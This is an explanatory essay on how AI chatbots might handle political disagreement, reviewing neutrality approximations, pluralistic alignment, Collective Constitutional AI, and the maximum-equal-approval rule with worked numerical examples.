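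People who disagree politically might agree on principles they already support for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Gabriel's main example is human rights. A religious believer may support them because human life is sacred, and someone else because they make people better off. But the rights with the widest support give the least guidance. Nearly everyone accepts a right not to suffer violence, but that right doesn't settle how a chatbot should answer a question about school vouchers. A right to education is more relevant, but rights to goods and services such as education have much less support around the world.

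Shared words can also hide disagreement. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. The guidelines converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed over what the principles meant and how to apply them. Political opponents may both endorse "fairness" because each expects their own version of it. To guard against this, Gabriel sets a demanding condition that people must still endorse the principles after seeing them put into practice.

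People could also choose principles from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, an imagined position in which nobody knows their own wealth, talents or beliefs. Someone who didn't know whether she was a Republican or a Democrat would have no reason to want an AI that helped either party. Gabriel thinks that people in this position would want AI to be safe, would probably want humans to keep some control, and might want AI to benefit the worst off most.

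That last preference depends on how people treat risk. Neuman notes that the economist John Harsanyi used a similar device and reached a different conclusion. Suppose one policy gives half the population 10 units of welfare and the other half 2, while another gives them 5 and 4. Someone equally likely to land in either half would pick the first policy if they wanted the best average (6 rather than 4.5), but the second if they wanted to protect the worst off (4 rather than 2).

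Real people can't reason from behind a veil of ignorance. As Neuman points out, a wealthy person who tries to set aside her identity still has a lifetime of experience as a wealthy person. A partisan who tries may decide that an impartial chooser would pick roughly what she already believes, much as survey respondents expected experts to agree with them and long reflection to support their views.

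Voting avoids having to imagine what people would choose, and Gabriel adds that it can make a target legitimate because people have actually endorsed it. But the losers have to accept a target they voted against. Majority votes also don't always produce a clear winner, as the French mathematician Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Suppose voters are choosing between balanced answers, expert judgment and each user's own views. A third of them rank the options in that order. Another third prefer expert judgment, then users' own views, then balanced answers. The rest prefer users' own views, then balanced answers, then expert judgment. Two-thirds of voters then prefer balanced answers to expert judgment, two-thirds prefer expert judgment to users' own views, and two-thirds prefer users' own views to balanced answers, so no option beats both of the others.

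Voters now prefer balanced answers to expert judgment, expert judgment to users' own views, and users' own views to balanced answers, each by two to one. The winner therefore depends on the order in which the organisers hold the votes. Voters who expected to win, as people in the surveys on procedures tended to, could easily blame the organisers for a loss, with some justification.

### Approximating neutrality

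A developer could instead try to build an AI that favours no political side. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that nobody can fully achieve this. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. An LLM's answers vary, so a model that was neutral on average could still give a slanted answer to a particular user. It would also be hard to confirm that a model was neutral, because the effects of its answers are uncertain and outsiders can't see its developers' intentions.

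They conclude that developers should aim for partial neutrality, and describe eight ways to approximate it:

| Approximation | What it involves | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | The AI declines to answer | Users may miss information they need |
| Avoidance | The AI gives related information without answering | The information may still hint at a side |
| Reasonable pluralism | The AI presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
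| Output transparency | The AI labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | The AI treats all users and similar topics alike | It can't adapt to a user's needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The AI mirrors each user's own bias | It may reinforce that bias |
| System transparency | The developer discloses the AI's overall biases | The biases remain |
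| Neutrality through diversity | Many AIs with different biases compete | Users get contradictory answers |

A developer can't adopt all eight, since an AI that mirrors each user's bias can't also treat all users alike. Some are also harder to carry out than they sound. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools, an AI might avoid the question by stating that the current share is 30%, and the user might take that as an endorsement of 30%.

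Political opponents have to tolerate little when an AI refuses to answer, because neither has to read the other's case. Refusal is fair only if the AI applies it evenly to both parties. Users would have trouble noticing if a model declined more questions from one party, because each user sees only their own refusals.

Transparency about an AI's politics works only if people keep using the AI after learning that it leans the other way. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would describe a system's leanings on economic and social issues and where they might come from. Such labels could make people more wary, as the warnings about ChatGPT's bias did. Some of that wariness would be justified. But if people in each party avoid systems with the other party's label, labelling will lead the two parties to use different AIs rather than give them one they both trust.

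Fisher and colleagues also tested which approximations of neutrality models already used. When asked for a political opinion, GPT-4o presented several views in 99% of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21%. These models are now old, and GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own. Rozado had used different prompts and measures and placed GPT-4o among the more slanted chatbots of 2024, so a model can present several views and still lean toward one side.

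### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people with conflicting values instead of one set of values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms of it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets:

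- An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer, such as expanding them widely, expanding them with exemptions, and leaving them as they are. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- A steerable model answers from whatever perspective it is given, such as putting access for people with limited mobility first.
- A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in some population do. If residents split 50%, 30% and 20% between the three options, so do the model's answers over many conversations.

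Overton pluralism requires people to accept answers that present their opponents' case next to their own. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. They don't specify how large that part must be. People who overestimate how many others share their opinion may think the opposing view doesn't qualify and see its inclusion as bias. The technical obstacles look smaller. An earlier method combined several models, each trained for a different community, and needed another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present several views.

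For a distributional model, the target is

P(answer from the model) ≈ P(answer from the population)

Sorensen and colleagues recommend matching how common each opinion is in a population mainly for simulating that population, such as when researchers try out a survey. This is an odd target for a public chatbot, because each user gets one answer, which may be one they oppose, and the chatbot would express harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Nobody has settled which population ChatGPT should match. Users who think most people agree with them would also think a perfectly matched model was slanted.

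Matching the whole population can also hide large errors about the groups within it. In an invented example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. In one group 80% choose yes, and in the other 20% do. A model that reverses the groups still gets the overall figure of 50% exactly right. For each group, though, the error is

½ × (|0.2 − 0.8| + |0.8 − 0.2|) = 0.6

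on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. A chatbot could match national opinion on vouchers in this way while misrepresenting both Republicans and Democrats.

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed research published up to October 2026. All the work on Overton pluralism that met their criteria measured coverage against the views of a whole population, and none of it checked separately whether each subgroup's views were covered. The subgroup check is more important for a politically divided country.

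### A constitution written by the public

In 2023, Anthropic and a research organisation called the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public draft principles for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 US adults voted on statements about how an AI should behave. They used Polis, an online platform where people agree with, disagree with or pass on each other's statements. The researchers first supplied 21 statements, and participants added 1,127. Moderation and the removal of duplicates left 275 in total.

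Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then scored each statement by its support in both:

Group-aware consensus = share of group A agreeing × share of group B agreeing

A statement needed a consensus score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. If both groups agreed with it at the same rate, that rate had to be about 85% (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). If 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed, about 73% of all participants would support the statement, but its consensus score would be only 0.36 (0.90 × 0.40).

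The rule left out divisive statements. Two of these were starting examples written by the researchers, one putting the common good ahead of individual rights and the other putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. A participant's statement that AI should not be trained on the principles of DEI also failed, because too few people overall agreed with it. The finished constitution had 75 principles, according to Anthropic (2023), including one that favours balanced information reflecting all sides. Huang and colleagues didn't ask participants how to trade one principle off against another, and left that to the model. So people agreed on this target partly because it didn't address what divided them.

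*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. That is only partly right, since the smaller group could block a statement that most participants liked. But this protection covers only the groups the software finds, so a religious minority of 2% spread across both groups could not block anything. The cut-off was also somewhat arbitrary, since Huang and colleagues chose it to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. A longer constitution would have let in more divisive statements.

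They then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test, most clearly about disability, but the two models' political leanings didn't measurably differ. Anthropic's post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports that both models' answers to survey questions were slightly closer to liberals' than to conservatives', so any conservatives who voted for impartiality to remove a left lean didn't get that result.

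A sceptic could also question how the organisers ran the process. The Collective Intelligence Project alone decided which statements to remove, including one that would have barred people with criminal records from using AI. The organisers balanced the sample by age, gender, income and geography, but not by party, and included only people who already knew something about generative AI. Paid raters compared the finished models, so nobody learned whether the people who had voted on the principles liked the models' answers.

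Technical decisions, such as how to handle conflicting ratings, can matter as much as who does the rating. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate AI answers to prompts about gender. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points better on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. Keeping every rating, including conflicting ones, reduced toxic output about 53% more than training on the majority's rating did. The two figures are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. But even if political opponents agree on who should do the rating, engineers still have an important choice to make about how to handle disagreement.

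### Maximum equal approval

Instead of asking people to agree on principles, Stray and colleagues ask which answers people on both sides approve of. They define a neutral answer as one with maximum equal approval. The rule begins with the answers that cannot gain approval from one side without losing it from the other, which together form the Pareto frontier. From these, it picks the answer with the smallest gap in approval:

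Gap = |conservative side's approval − liberal side's approval|

The average scores from PARETO, on a scale from 0 to 1, show how this works.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | On the frontier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | Yes |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | No |

Grok's default has as small a gap as the balanced answer, but it isn't on the frontier because both sides prefer the balanced answer. GPT's default is on the frontier, since switching to the balanced answer would somewhat lower liberal approval, but its gap is much larger, so the rule selects the balanced answer. A rule based only on the gap would have rated Grok's answer as equally good, and could even have selected an answer that both sides hated equally.

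The table only illustrates the rule, which the study applies issue by issue. That matters for a model like Grok, whose leans on different issues largely cancel out in the average. The balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues. GPT's and Gemini's defaults won on three each and Claude's on two, so two short paragraphs of equal length aren't always the best way to satisfy both sides. The rule can only choose among answers that have been tested, and the study compared only eight kinds.

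Choosing the answer with the smallest gap can lead to strange results. Suppose one answer scores 0.60 with conservatives and 0.61 with liberals, and another scores 0.90 and 0.605. Both are on the frontier, because the second is slightly less popular with liberals. The rule picks the first because its gap is smaller, even though the second scores 0.30 higher with conservatives and only 0.005 lower with liberals. One alternative is to pick the answer whose lower score is highest, which would be the second. In PARETO, Stray and colleagues found that this alternative gave similar results, so the problem may be rare.

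This target is less likely to raise false hopes than a vote on principles, because people judge actual answers. They still have to accept answers that include their opponents' arguments alongside their own.

Distrust is a bigger problem, because the rule treats it as information about the answer. Suppose that conservatives come to distrust AI and rate everything 0.10 lower than before. The balanced answer then scores 0.58 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals. An answer with a mild conservative lean, which would have scored 0.72 and 0.62, now scores 0.62 with both groups and wins. The chosen answer moves to the right although nobody's opinion of the issue has changed. Politicians on either side could exploit this by attacking a chatbot until its developer adjusted it. Distrust didn't have this effect in PARETO, but its readers didn't know which model had written each text.

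### False balance and disputed facts

Giving two sides equal space can make a weak position look as credible as a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that answers state how much support or certainty each view has, although they add that LLMs were poor at this in 2024. Stray and colleagues reply that an idea with enough believers to cause a public controversy is no longer fringe, and that factions shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. They would still make exceptions, such as for incitement to imminent violence.

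One proposed statistical method chooses which positions to include based on how many people share them. If an answer has room for k positions, every like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population gets one. With five positions, a group needs 20% of the population. A view held by 4% would be guaranteed a place only in an answer with 25 positions, which would be too long for most people to read.

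This method keeps out most fringe views about values, but it would let in a false belief held by 30% of the public. Stray and colleagues expect approval to favour accuracy on factual questions too, since readers will object to misleading arguments from the other side. This hypothesis is untested, and some evidence is discouraging. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who used AI fact-checkers followed wrong verdicts about as readily as right ones. Readers can object only to errors they notice, and they have less reason to look for errors that help their own side.

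A deeper problem arises when one side has the better evidence. Readers on the other side may approve less of an answer that presents it clearly, and a developer seeking equal approval could be tempted to tone it down. Stray and colleagues oppose this, writing that better arguments should persuade people and that an AI designed never to change anyone's mind would have to hide the facts most likely to do so. But their rule measures approval, so it can't distinguish a drop caused by an unfair argument from one caused by a convincing argument.

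A developer could judge answers to factual questions by accuracy and answers to value questions by equal approval. Political opponents would then have to agree on which questions are factual. Sorensen and colleagues would call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if an overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would agree with it. That test works for the moon landing. The model with the public constitution defended the landing on scientific grounds, while the other model declined to answer. The test is less helpful for whether human activity causes climate change, where the science is much more settled than public opinion.

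### What happens to minorities?

Equal approval protects the smaller side of a dispute better than average approval does. Suppose that 80% of people are on one side of an issue, and that PARETO's scores apply. An answer giving only the majority's case would have an average approval of

0.8 × 0.745 + 0.2 × 0.475 ≈ 0.69

That is slightly above the balanced answer's 0.685, so a developer who maximised average approval would leave out the minority's case. Under maximum equal approval, the minority's approval counts as much as the majority's, however small the minority is.

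That protection applies to a minority only if it counts as a side in the dispute. Transgender athletes, for example, are a tiny part of the population, and most people on either side of the dispute about them are not transgender. The rule gives no extra weight to those who would have to live with a policy, and the answer may leave out a group too small to count as a side.

Some legal scholars also argue that treating unequal groups equally preserves the inequality between them. Stray and colleagues take this objection seriously but give three replies. First, less powerful groups are often smaller, so equal weight already helps them. Second, openly favouring one side would drive away the other, and the aim is an information source that both trust. Third, opponents often disagree about which of them has more power. The third reply is the strongest in American politics, where each party can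 point to institutions that it thinks the other controls. It is weaker where the imbalance is obvious, and Stray and colleagues accept that one side's approval may sometimes deserve more weight.

Seeking a single answer is also risky because, as Neuman warns, a moderate answer can conceal groups of people with incompatible values. The balanced answers in PARETO avoided this by stating each side's case separately. A compromise position might get equal approval too, but it would tell readers less about what their opponents believe.

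### One AI for everyone or one for each camp?

If a shared target is so hard to agree on, each camp could use its own AI. Fisher and colleagues compare this to a marketplace of ideas, in which individual newspapers lean one way but readers can choose among them. People would only have to accept that others will use systems they dislike. They wouldn't have to decide where the political middle is or read opposing arguments they didn't ask for. But there would need to be AIs with a real range of views, and Fisher and colleagues noted in 2025 that most models leaned liberal. People would also need reliable information about which way each one leaned.

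Taken further, this idea leads to a separate AI for each person, and researchers disagree about whether to call that pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as a form of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a separate aim, because an AI can predict exactly what one user wants without representing anyone else's view. Their distinction is useful here because an AI that pleased each voucher supporter and opponent separately would not help them agree.

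Personal assistants may also pull users back toward their old opinions. Tomašev and colleagues model the assistant's estimate of a user's values this way:

New estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × user's current values

Here λ is how quickly the assistant learns. If the user's values move at a steady speed v, the assistant's estimate ends up v/λ behind them. With λ at 0.1, the estimate is ten steps behind.

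The model also assumes that people use an assistant more when it shares their values, whether or not those values suit their circumstances. This can produce what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap, in which the user and the assistant drift away from the rest of society together and the user sees no reason to stop relying on it. That agreement could make it harder for a partisan to notice when she and the AI are both wrong. These results come from equations and simulations, not from observing users. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's memory changed its political answers only slightly.

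Stray and colleagues prefer one source that everyone trusts to several sources that opposing groups trust separately, because people who don't share information find it harder to settle anything else. They argue that a society needs at least a few AI systems that people on all sides use and trust. They don't want every AI to be neutral, and accept that there are good reasons to build some for advocacy. They leave open whether an AI that openly took a side could earn the trust of all sides, since mediators with close ties to a conflict sometimes succeed.

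Separate AIs also suit only some tasks. Neighbours who disagree about school vouchers can each have an assistant help them write to their senator, but an AI that advises the state government can make only one recommendation.

People who disagree politically could use separate AIs and avoid agreeing on most of what those AIs say, but they would still have to agree on some common limits. Sorensen and colleagues favour letting users steer a model within an acceptable range, and mention hate speech as something a developer might exclude. Political opponents disagree about what counts as hate speech, and each side may support a limit because it expects the limit to restrict the other side's AI.
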